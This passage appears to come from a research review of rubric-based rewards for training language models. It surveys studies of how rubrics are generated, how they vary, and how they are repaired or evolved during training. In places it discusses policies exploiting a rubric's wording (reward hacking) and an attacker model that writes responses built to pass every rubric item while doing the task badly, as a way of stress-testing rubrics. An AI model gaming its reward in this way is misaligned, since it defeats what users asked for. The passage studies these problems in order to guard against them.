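The human rubrics were also checked more thoroughly. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote rubrics without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two, keeping only criteria they agreed on and removing anything subjective or inessential. The team then checked for contradictions and overlaps and tried some rubrics on other responses. The generated rubrics were mostly the output of a single prompt, so the 27-point gap is partly a difference between reviewed rubrics and first drafts.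 Having the model revise its own draft didn't help, but a second writer might raise objections that the model would not.

The paper's claim that models fill their rubrics with irrelevant items is less well supported. Across five methods of generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the items had no match in the human rubric, a share Zhang and colleagues call the hallucination rate. Two items match only if they would accept or reject essentially the same responses. A sensible item therefore counts as a hallucination if no annotator thought of it, or if only one did and the reviewer removed it for that reason. For the landlord's email, "Gives a number to call" could easily be missing from the human rubric for either reason.

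Another measurement in the same paper suggests a much smaller problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each item was to the instruction, and put 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, for invented or irrelevant requirements. The generated items were also more often both strict and unnecessary (13.7% against 8.4%). The rating model may share the generator's biases, but these figures are probably closer to what most readers mean by hallucination.

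The accuracy results don't depend on matching items, so none of this affects them. On difficult pairs, the same judge reached very different verdicts depending on who had written its rubric, and its verdicts usually matched people's preferences less well when a model had written it.

### Three rubrics from the same writer

The same writer can produce different rubrics. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues measured this using software fixes in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (November 2026). They adapted the agentic rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues, which a model writes after exploring the code. They told the writer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that any correct fix should be able to satisfy every item, so the items shouldn't require a particular location or method unless the task gave a reason to.

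The researchers had the writer produce three rubrics independently for each of 100 tasks, with the same instructions each time. GPT-5.4 then marked four fixes per task, each five times under every rubric. The standard deviation between repeated marks under one rubric averaged 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare rubrics, the researchers averaged the five marks, which removes most of the judge's random variation. The standard deviation between the three averages was 0.081, about four times as large.

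The order of the responses matters most for training. Two rubrics for the same task produced the same ranking of the four fixes for only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks. Repeated marking under a single rubric was much more consistent, with all five rounds giving the same ranking for 63 tasks. A policy trained on one of these rubrics would often learn to prefer a different fix from a policy trained on another, even though the task, writer and judge were the same.

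On average, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good. Gerek and colleagues calculated how often a fix that passed the project's tests scored higher than one that failed them, and the figures were 84.2%, 84.2% and 81.8%. Over thousands of prompts, some of the random differences between the sets should cancel out, since one rubric is too strict about a point where another is too lax. Mistakes the model makes every time it writes a rubric won't cancel out, and comparing three rubrics by the same model can't reveal them.

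Repeated marking measures how consistent the marks are, not how accurate they are, so the four-to-one ratio doesn't show that rating error was only a quarter as large as item-sampling error. In one task, the issue asked for a new default permission setting for uploaded files. Four fixes made the same effective change and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. The judge must have been wrong about at least one of them, and the repeat test wasn't designed to catch that. The ratio also depends on the judge's settings, because GPT-5.4's marks varied more when it reasoned before answering.

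In another case from the study, the generated rubric was more faithful to the request than the tests people had written. The request was to fix an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, which crashed when a user entered a year outside the allowed range. Most of the fixes made the program return the value it already used for other invalid dates. The project's tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which wasn't in the issue, so all fifteen submitted fixes failed. Nine of the simplest fixes got full marks on the rubric. Checks written by people can therefore also depart from the request, especially when the person writing them already has one solution in mind.

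### Other models and other wordings

Rubrics can differ more systematically between writers than between one writer's attempts. GER-Eval, a study by Siro and colleagues described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, found that generated rubrics were consistent within a model but differed considerably between models. This is compatible with the variation that Gerek and colleagues measured, because a model can cover the same broad topics every time and still vary on the details that decide close cases. The three sets that Gerek and colleagues compared had nearly the same number of items and the same division of weight between broad topics, but the particular items changed.

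If each model writes rubrics in its own way, choosing a model to write them also means choosing an interpretation of the instruction, much as choosing a judge does when judges apply broad principles. A developer who regenerates a list with the same model and gets similar items has evidence of how that model tends to write rubrics, not of what the instruction's author meant. The survey concludes that generating rubrics once and applying them to every model is a mistake. That conclusion is too strong if the rubrics are good, because nearly all the judges in RubricBench did about equally well with human-written rubrics.

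*GrowLoop* (2026), which develops a rubric for conversations from human judgements, reports a similar result. With that rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with expert labels 86.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 83.6%. The researchers measured agreement on the same 200 responses they had used to develop the rubric, so both figures are probably too high. The small difference between them is still some evidence that a rubric can carry over from one judge to another.

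Judges that agree because they share a rubric may all be misreading the request in the same way. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges evaluate the output of 32 language models. They report that sharing only the structure of a rubric restored 62% of the judges' total agreement. A developer could therefore introduce a rubric, see agreement rise, and conclude that the judges now understood the task, when much of the rise came from giving them the same headings. The judges also agreed least on the best outputs, where a careful reading of the request would matter most.

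The wording of an item may affect its mark more directly. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each item, without the conversation or the response. The classifier still did better than chance on medical items written by doctors and on items for research reports.

Even a perfect judge could produce this result. Most responses will satisfy "Recommends seeing a doctor", and few will satisfy an item that asks for a rare side effect by name. A classifier can learn which kinds of item are difficult and use that to predict correct verdicts quite well. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this possibility, so they also changed the responses and the items to see whether the verdicts changed accordingly.

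In one test, a model wrote one response meant to satisfy a rubric item and another meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the response stayed the same and the item's meaning was reversed, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. The judge was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and a model of similar size wrote the altered texts, so some of the failures may come from responses or items that didn't reverse the meaning as intended. Larger judges might do much better, but the results suggest that a small judge can give an item its usual mark without taking enough account of the response.

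If the judge passes every email on "Is it friendly?" regardless of tone, the item has no influence on training, even though the rubric appears to cover friendliness. An edited rubric can also do well on a validation benchmark but change the judge's preferences on other material, and training transfers that change to the policy.

### Writers with more to go on

Most of the generated rubrics in RubricBench came from a model that had only the instruction and a general prompt. Giving a model better information can improve its rubrics. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that rubrics written without examples matched human ones poorly on medical and research questions. Giving the model human rubrics for similar questions made its rubrics more like the experts' and better at identifying good responses. For a question about a child's fever, for instance, the model could be given rubrics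 that doctors had written for other questions about fever.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the writer considerably more help. The system produces rubrics for financial research, where a useful item often has to contain a correct figure. Experts write general guidance about evidence, calculations and the weight of different requirements. Models turn this guidance into criteria for 200 common tasks, and experts screen the results. For each question, a writer model (GPT-5.6 Sol) finds the relevant criteria, searches for sources and computes the expected values. A reviewer from another model family (Claude Opus 5) reopens every source and repeats the calculations. Ordinary code rejects drafts that break the rules, and a person steps in when the process fails.

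The researchers compared the generated rubrics with expert rubrics from three finance benchmarks. In the table, coverage is the percentage of the expert's items that the generated rubric matches in both requirement and expected value. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau between the two rubrics' orderings of eight responses. Each column's comparison is with the best of five other generators, which may differ between columns.

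| Benchmark | Coverage, best other | Coverage, FinAutoRubric | Rank agreement, best other | Rank agreement, FinAutoRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigFinanceBench | 32.5 | 60.8 | 0.522 | 0.616 |
| FrontierFinance | 32.9 | 40.7 | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 46.4 | 80.8 | 0.620 | 0.678 |

The gain in coverage is large on two of the benchmarks, but the gain in rank agreement is less certain, because outside BigFinanceBench the differences from the best other generator are within noise. When the researchers ignored the expected values and matched items only on what they required an answer to address, the other generators covered between 47% and 95% of the experts' items. Those generators had mostly identified what to check but lacked the right answers. A rubric can therefore fail because its writer misread the task or because the writer didn't know the facts, and research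 helps mainly with missing facts.

Three analysts also compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. The analysts work for the company that built the system, and they were choosing a rubric to grade with, so the comparison didn't test whether either rubric matched the intention behind the question. Lee and colleagues say their automated review doesn't establish that an ambiguous question was read as its author meant it. They also didn't use the rubrics to train a policy.

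Their system does handle some ambiguities well. When the evidence supports several conventions for a calculation, the rubric keeps a separate accepted value for each. A response can follow any one convention but can't mix them. The reviewers can also remove requirements that aren't in the question. In a rubric about a company's debt ratios, they dropped a requirement to trace every input to an official filing and moved points towards the two ratios the user had asked for.

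Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained the writer without new human labels for each question. After an initial stage of imitating about 207,000 example rubrics, the writer produces eight rubrics for a question. A fixed model writes one response to satisfy each rubric, and a judge marks every response under all the valid rubrics. With *m* valid rubrics, the main reward for a rubric is

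*r* = (*s*₁/*P*₁ + *s*₂/*P*₂ + … + *s*ₘ/*P*ₘ) / *m*,

where *s* is the score its response gets under one of the rubrics and *P* is the most that rubric can award. Suppose one rubric for the landlord's email asks only for fewer than 100 words. The email written for it may leave out the hours of the cut and so lose marks under the other rubrics, which gives the narrow rubric a low reward.

On 700 questions with expert rubrics, rankings of eight responses based on the trained 14-billion-parameter model's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.46 with the experts' rankings. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5.2's rubrics and 0.18 for those of an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At least by this measure, a small model can learn to write rubrics about as well as a much larger one.

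The correlation is still moderate, and it falls to 0.18 among the three responses the expert rubric ranked highest. That is worrying for training, where the responses come from one policy and are often close in quality. The reward could also reinforce a misreading that the rubrics share. If all eight took "short" to mean under 100 words, an email under that limit would do well on every one. Most of the example rubrics also came from RubricHub, and in the experiments on reward hacking, that collection's rubrics mainly rewarded responses for including things.

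### A rubric as one draw

These results are easier to interpret if we think of a rubric as one of many that a reasonable writer might have produced. Shan and Shao describe this using probability. General principles make some rubrics more likely than others before anyone has seen a prompt. The prompt then narrows these to a distribution of suitable rubrics, and any particular rubric is one draw from it. Most training methods generate a single rubric and treat it as the standard. On this view, a policy that exploits the rubric has overfitted to one draw, much as a student might learn the answers to one exam paper without learning the subject.

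Training could instead reward the average score over all the reasonable rubrics. Suppose that "short" means under 100 words in 30% of the rubrics for the landlord's email, under 150 words in another 30%, and containing nothing a tenant doesn't need in the remaining 40%. The useful 130-word email fails the first reading and passes the other two, so it earns 0.7 on this point. The 80-word email with the holiday news passes both word limits but fails the third reading, so it earns 0.6. An 80-word email with nothing unnecessary earns 1.0. If the single rubric drawn had required under 100 words, the 130-word email would have earned 0 and the email with the holiday news 1.

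Averaging therefore favours responses that are acceptable under most readings, without anyone deciding which reading is correct. It may also reduce the reward a policy gets from exploiting a particular wording, since an exploit that works on one wording may fail on another. Shan and Shao present averaging as a direction that still needs testing.

The measurements from software fixes allow a rough estimate of the cost of averaging out differences between rubrics. If rubrics vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.081, the average of three varies by about 0.047, still more than twice the judge's own variation of 0.020. Matching the judge's variation would take about 17 rubrics. At the median price of $0.25 per rubric that Gerek and colleagues report, that is a little over $4 per task before any marking. For a training set the size of RLCF's 130,000 instructions, the rubrics alone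 would cost more than half a million dollars, although simple instructions would need much cheaper rubrics than software tasks do.

A larger problem is that the rubrics a model tends to write may not resemble those that reasonable people would write. In RubricBench, sampling 32 rubrics worked no better than sampling four, presumably because the extra ones repeated the same omissions. If a model almost always turns "short" into a word limit, more samples from it will mostly produce more word limits. Using several models might widen the range, since GER-Eval found that their rubrics differed considerably, but models can also omit the same things.

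The average also depends on how common each reading is, and the percentages in the example were invented. Someone could estimate them by asking landlords what they mean by "short", but this particular landlord might not use the word the way most do.

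## Repairing rubrics before and during training

The simplest way to find out what this landlord means by "short" is to ask, but the landlord may not know yet. The landlord might say "under 100 words", then read the 130-word email, notice the advice about filling a kettle, and decide to send it. A list fixed in advance would then be wrong in the landlord's own judgment, even if everyone had read it correctly.

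### Criteria that change as people grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes people revising their criteria in this way. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs. EvalGen proposes criteria based on the developer's prompt and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as a question for a judge model. The developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine people who worked with language models in industry tried it.

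In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants grading model outputs changed the criteria they were using as they graded. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output. Others kept a criterion's wording but interpreted it differently as they saw more outputs. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't fully write down some criteria before seeing outputs. The study had nine participants, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how often.

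When an author adds a criterion to a rubric, they have usually discovered a requirement they already had. A landlord who objects to an email with the wrong street name hasn't changed their mind, even if they never thought to forbid that mistake. A change in how the author reads an existing word is harder to classify. Suppose the landlord asked for a "short" email and accepts one of 130 words. They may have realised that "short" was there to save tenants' time, and that this email does so. Or they may have read ten rambling emails first, which made 130 words look short. In the second case the landlord's standard has slipped, and a rubric revised to match it would reward the policy for lowering that standard with rambling emails.

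So even a very good rubric writer can't always capture the intended reading at the start. A workable definition of the intended reading is the one the author would stand by after seeing a fair range of responses. This definition gives a reason to revise rubrics, and it implies that the author should approve the revisions. In most published repair methods, however, a model looks at the responses instead of the author.

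### Attacking a list before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that looks for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. It starts with items a model has written from the instruction alone. An attacker model writes a response meant to pass every item while doing the task badly. If a verifier gives the response full marks, another model checks whether the flaw is real and serious. If so, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one if the bad response now fails at least one item and a reviewer model judges that the other valid items have been preserved. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

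In one example, the list for a question about the capital of France checks only for Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the city's location. An attacker working on the landlord's list might well write the 80-word email that is half about a holiday.

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known, and measured how often a rubric scored it higher. Rubrics written in one go did so 70.1% of the time, the best earlier method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws and didn't write a bad response, so having an actual response to examine seems to matter. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark going from 4.36 items to 4.66.

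The researchers also wrote rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot requests and trained three policies on them. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons, some by tiny margins. For Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 40.0% before training to 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the next best method.

However, no step looks for good responses that fail the rubric, since the attacker searches only for bad ones that pass. "Under 100 words" could survive every round, because the useful 130-word email that it wrongly rejects would never come up. A repair could even introduce such an item, since the system accepts a revision only if it makes the list stricter on at least one response. The reviewer might object, and the accuracy figures suggest that repairs don't add such items often enough to cancel the benefit. But the reviewer and the judge of which flaws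 are serious are both models, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can pass into the rubric.

### Holding a human rubric still

A judge may interpret even a good rubric differently on different occasions. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method that addresses this by locking the rubric. A model converts the human rubric into a detailed checklist once, and the system stores the checklist with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and must cite evidence from the text, and a program checks that evidence where it can. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks to the human raters' scale.

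On argumentative essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human scores rose from 0.46 for direct scoring to 0.71. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. Calibrating the direct scores on the same number of examples raised agreement only to 0.54, so calibration doesn't explain the whole gain. The lock's own contribution is less certain, because agreement on the essays was 0.68 without it, with a standard error of 0.05. On summaries, two Llama judges did better with an earlier checklist method.

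Hong and colleagues used RULERS to evaluate texts, not to train a model. It would be hard to combine with a separate rubric for every prompt, because nobody has 200 human-scored responses to a prompt like the landlord's request. Hong and colleagues also point out that a vague rubric stays vague after locking. The 200 examples may make up for this a little, because they show how raters applied the rubric to real cases, including any unwritten conventions they followed.

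### Items that need a phrase in the instruction

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, limit what a model may add to a rubric. Their judge decides whether an agent that operates a computer or phone through its screen has completed a task. A model sorts the instruction into one of eight categories, such as deleting something or sending a message, and retrieves that category's standing rubric. It then adds zero to two items specific to the instruction, each of which must be supported by an explicit phrase, value or constraint in it.

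One task was to add text to the top of a note, and the agent put it below the existing text. Earlier judges passed the attempt because the text was there. The new method rejected it because its extra items checked where the text was placed.

On 1,409 recorded attempts, the method's average F1 was 86.6, against 84.9 and 81.1 for two earlier methods. When Xiong and colleagues used it to train an agent with 8 billion parameters, the agent's success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.9%. Training with the best alternative judge gave 23.1%, and the 0.8-point difference is about the size of the reported variation in the method's own result. Removing the instruction-specific items lowered F1 by 2.0 points. No experiment kept those items and dropped the rule about phrases, so the value of the rule by itself is unknown.

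It is still the most direct safeguard among these methods against rubric items the user never asked for. For example, it would have ruled out the conciseness item in RLCF's dyspraxia checklist. It can't prevent a misreading of a phrase that is in the prompt, since an item requiring "under 100 words" could be justified by the word "short". It suits tasks where the user states most of the requirements, because unstated ones, such as refusing dangerous requests, would have to come from a standing rubric.

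### New items from pairs of responses

A list can also fall behind as the policy learns, because new faults appear that nobody had reason to mention. Unlike Rubric Dropout, OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds new items at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
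2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads one response from each side, together with the existing items. It looks for differences that the items don't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into new items with positive weights. It repeats this for all eight pairs.
3. Another call merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new items.
4. The judge marks the policy's responses on the old and new items together, and GRPO updates the policy.

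o3-mini receives no training in this process. It is prompted to find differences and to base each new item on one of the responses. This is nearly the reverse of the rule for screen-operating agents, which requires each added item to come from the instruction.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and on expert science prompts, with human-written rubric items for both. In the table below, the middle column is for a variant in which o3-mini received one response at a time, and the last column is for the version that uses the previous step's policy as the control.

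| Test | Human items only | Plus items from single responses | Plus items from pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written items, general prompts | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Human-written items, expert prompts | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

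The gain over human items alone reaches 8.6 points on AlpacaEval but only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for part of it.

The first two rows are a useful check against human judgement, because the researchers kept the new items out of these tests and the policy could gain only by satisfying what people had written. It gained about two points on each, so the extra items didn't crowd out the original ones. But comparing pairs was hardly better here than reading single responses, and its advantage shows up mainly where a judge model picks a favourite. Comparing pairs may bring out real qualities that the human writers missed, or whatever judge models tend to like.

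The researchers don't report asking anyone whether the new items suited the prompts, and one of their own examples shows why such a check matters. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the human item rewards saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses say so, and one adds, "This reaction is specific to CO2". That is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but the researchers present the addition as a good quality that a fixed list would overlook. An item rewarding that sentence would separate the two responses perfectly and meet the rule that each item must come from a response, but it would also train the policy to state an error.

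In another example, a user has the chemical glyoxal in their lab and wants an economical plan for turning it into a particular product, with the hazards identified. Experts wrote 20 items, and OnlineRubrics added 13. Some of the additions fit the request, such as one that links the hazards to each step. Others give credit for a purification strategy or advice on scaling up beyond the laboratory. One requires the plan to start from glyoxal "unless a significant economic or safety advantage" justifies something else, an exception the user never offered. The expert item requiring glyoxal stays on the list, which limits the harm. But the new items are worth 43 points and the experts' positive items 51, so nearly half of the available credit comes from items no person wrote.

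The mathematical case for adding items has the same gap. The researchers suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of items and that the rubric contains only some of them. They then show that

‖true update − rubric's update‖ ≤ *G* × *W*,

where *W* is the total weight of the missing items and *G* depends on the policy. Adding a missing item lowers *W* and so tightens the bound. The proof covers lists that are incomplete but contain nothing wrong. If a new item with weight *v* isn't part of the true reward, the same reasoning gives *G* × (*W* + *v*). For a landlord whose list lacks items worth 3 points, an irrelevant item worth 2 points would raise the last factor from 3 to 5.

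### Choosing which items to keep

Adding items at every step keeps lengthening the list, so some methods also remove them. *DR Tulu* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies evolving rubrics to research questions that need long answers. It always keeps the initial items but only some of the newer ones. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its own adaptation of this method, in which a model writes one to five items from differences among eight responses each time a prompt comes up. The system drops any added item on which all eight responses score the same, and keeps up to five of the others, choosing those whose scores have the largest standard deviation.

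This method selects items only by how well they separate responses. Suppose one of eight emails is rude and four mention a kettle. An item on rudeness has a standard deviation of 0.33, because seven emails pass and one fails. An item requiring a mention of a kettle has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes/no item. If there isn't room for both, the method keeps the kettle item and drops the rudeness item. The permanent items offer some protection, since the kettle item can't replace anything on the original list.

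RARE, the method Tian and colleagues propose, also removes items from the original list, but only those that every current response passes in full. Such an item adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on that GRPO update. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of these items with new ones about differences between the responses that the rest of the list doesn't capture, and the judge grades the same responses again. GPT-5.4 isn't rewarded for its items or trained during the process. The researchers tried instructing it to look for good qualities, for flaws, or for both.

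Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write video scripts and scored the results on twelve fixed measures. The model averaged 72.0 out of 100 with fixed rubrics, 75.8 with RARE when the new items targeted flaws, and 74.0 with RARE when they targeted good qualities. With their adaptation of DR Tulu's method, it scored 70.4, below its average with fixed rubrics. This is weak evidence against DR Tulu because Shao and colleagues designed it for a different task.

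An item that every response passes is still useful, because it would penalise a later response that failed it. The items that a policy satisfies first are often the plainest parts of the request. Once all eight emails name Tuesday, RARE could drop that item, and a later email that left out the day would lose no marks. In one of the paper's cases, RARE replaced a check that each script contained everything the user had asked for with a check that the events had a coherent cause. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure, but didn't explain the supernatural events, fell from full marks to zero on that item. Many viewers would also want an explanation, though some ghost stories are better without one.

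Tian and colleagues checked for this kind of loss and report that later scripts still mostly met the earlier requirements. Their fixed measures, which include fulfilling the request, improved in all four categories. They also ran the best human check among the methods that change items during training. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the script from the model trained on fixed rubrics in 13. Changing the items therefore led to scripts that people liked better, but it is harder to say whether those scripts came closer to what a user meant, because GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and there was no human author to ask.

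### Training the writer alongside the policy

A rubric writer can also learn during training, and its reward then determines which way the standard moves. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, attach two small sets of trainable weights to one base model, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. At each step the model produces several answers and several rubrics for the same question, and a judge marks every answer under every rubric. The policy's reward is an answer's average score over all the rubrics, which is close to the averaging that Shan and Shao suggest. The writer's reward for a rubric is

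*r* = 0.25 × (separation + diversity + alignment + usefulness).

Separation is the standard deviation of the answers' scores, and diversity measures how much the items differ from one another. Alignment is a judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric. For usefulness, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the reward is how much their scores improve under the reference rubric.

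Ding and colleagues call the process adversarial because sharper rubrics expose weaknesses that the policy then has to fix. But the rubric writer gains nothing by making the policy fail, since a rubric that every answer fails separates answers no better than one that every answer passes.

The reference rubrics came from HealthBench, so two of the four parts of the writer's reward tie it to criteria that doctors wrote. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without that tie, which kept the rewards for separation and diversity but measured usefulness by improvement under the writer's own rubric. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a standard goes astray when it changes without an outside reference. The table gives percentages for the 4-billion-parameter model. RaR-Medicine, from Gunjal and colleagues, is a set of medical questions with model-written rubrics.

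| Training | HealthBench, hard cases | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Doctors' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics, with doctors' as reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Changing rubrics, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without a reference, the policy gained ten points on the doctors' criteria, even though its reward never used them. Rewarding separation can evidently lead a writer to things doctors care about. Scores on the other two tests fell, and on FollowBench, which tests explicit instructions, the version with a reference scored 19 points higher.

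Training on the doctors' fixed rubrics led to about as large a fall, so the cause may not be drift. Narrow medical training could explain both falls. The success of the version with a reference is odd, since it isn't obvious why staying close to medical rubrics would help a model follow instructions about other subjects. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

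They also tested the rubric writer against human preferences, using RubricBench. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 50.7% before joint training to 51.9% after it (51.0% without the reference), and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Human-written rubrics brought most judges on that benchmark to about 85%. Joint training therefore improved the policy a good deal but barely narrowed the accuracy gap between the model's rubrics and human-written ones.

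### Separating responses in the old order

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, reward the writer only for separating responses. Their method, RACE, uses one 8-billion-parameter model for both jobs and switches between training it to answer and training it to write rubrics. If the answers to a prompt vary but their scores hardly do, RACE treats the rubric as having failed. It stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers for later practice. A new rubric for that prompt then earns

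*r* = *m* / max(|*m*₀|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1,

where *m*₀ is the gap between the two answers' scores under the old rubric and *m* is the gap under the new one. If the new rubric reverses their order, *m* is negative and so is the reward.

The failed rubric's scores therefore determine which answer counts as better, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Say the old rubric gave 0.8 to both the useful 130-word email and the 80-word email with the holiday news, and the tie-breaking rule labels the second one better. A new rubric with an item against irrelevant news puts the useful email ahead by 0.2 and earns −1. A new rubric with a 100-word limit puts the holiday email ahead by 0.2 and earns 1. The writer would learn the wrong item, the word limit, because it matched an arbitrary tie-break.

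About a quarter of the groups in RACE's training were tied, meaning every answer got the same score. RACE discards groups whose answers are nearly identical and adds tied groups with more varied answers to the practice set.

The accidents evidently don't dominate, because the rubrics improved by outside measures. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, they scored 65.7% on RewardBench 2, a test of picking better responses, against 63.4% for a similar method that switches between the two jobs on a fixed schedule. The policy averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, against 71.3 for the similar method. Those benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, where a response is usually right or wrong, so they offer little evidence about the rubrics' interpretation of loosely worded requests. Chen and colleagues rely on benchmarks and judge models, and report no human ratings and no comparison of the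 rubric items with the instructions behind them.

They do report that the items became more concrete during training, with the share containing a specific expected value rising from 10.1% to 18.0%. They count this as progress, and it is for questions with a definite answer. For a request like the landlord's, though, adding a specific expected value means replacing "short" with "100 words".

### Rewarding agreement with preferences

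Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a rubric writer against preferences recorded in a dataset. Their method, Rubric-ARM, alternates between training the writer and training a judge, and trains the policy only afterwards. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt, and the judge uses it to choose between two responses. The writer earns 1 if the choice matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't, so an irrelevant item that separates the responses earns nothing unless it also favors the preferred one.

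However, a rubric may point to the preferred response for the wrong reason. If the preferred email happens to be shorter, "under 100 words" is rewarded as much as "contains nothing a tenant does not need". Over many prompts, a rubric writer that relies on bad reasons should fail more often, unless the preferences themselves favour short answers. The recorded preferences also aren't always human. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, one source of data for the first stage of training.

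Rubric-ARM's accuracy averaged 74.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for a version whose writer and judge were trained only to imitate examples. Most of that advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues gave both writers' rubrics to a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with scores of 68.5% and 68.0%. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks also differed, but it suggests that much of the gain came from a better judge or from conventions the two models had come to share in training. If a rubric works only with the judge it was trained with, a person reading its items can't be sure what they require.

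### Asking the author about the changes

Applying Shan and Shao's measure of drift to the original and revised rubrics could show how much any of these methods changes the standard. A low correlation between the two sets of scores wouldn't by itself be a reason to reject the revision, because these methods change the rubric on purpose. The landlord who came to like the 130-word email, for example, would want the scores to change.

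The responses most useful to check are those whose ranking changes when the rubric is revised. If the revision reverses the order of two emails, someone can show both to the requester and ask which is better. This takes much less of the requester's time than reviewing every new rubric item, and it lets the requester's view develop through seeing examples, as happened with the people who tried EvalGen. Including a few pairs that the requester had already judged would help to show whether their own standard had drifted.

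If the prompts came from old chatbot logs, a developer would have to ask other people what they would have meant by them. But the experts who wrote the glyoxal items could have said within minutes whether a plan for laboratory-bench work needs advice on scaling up.
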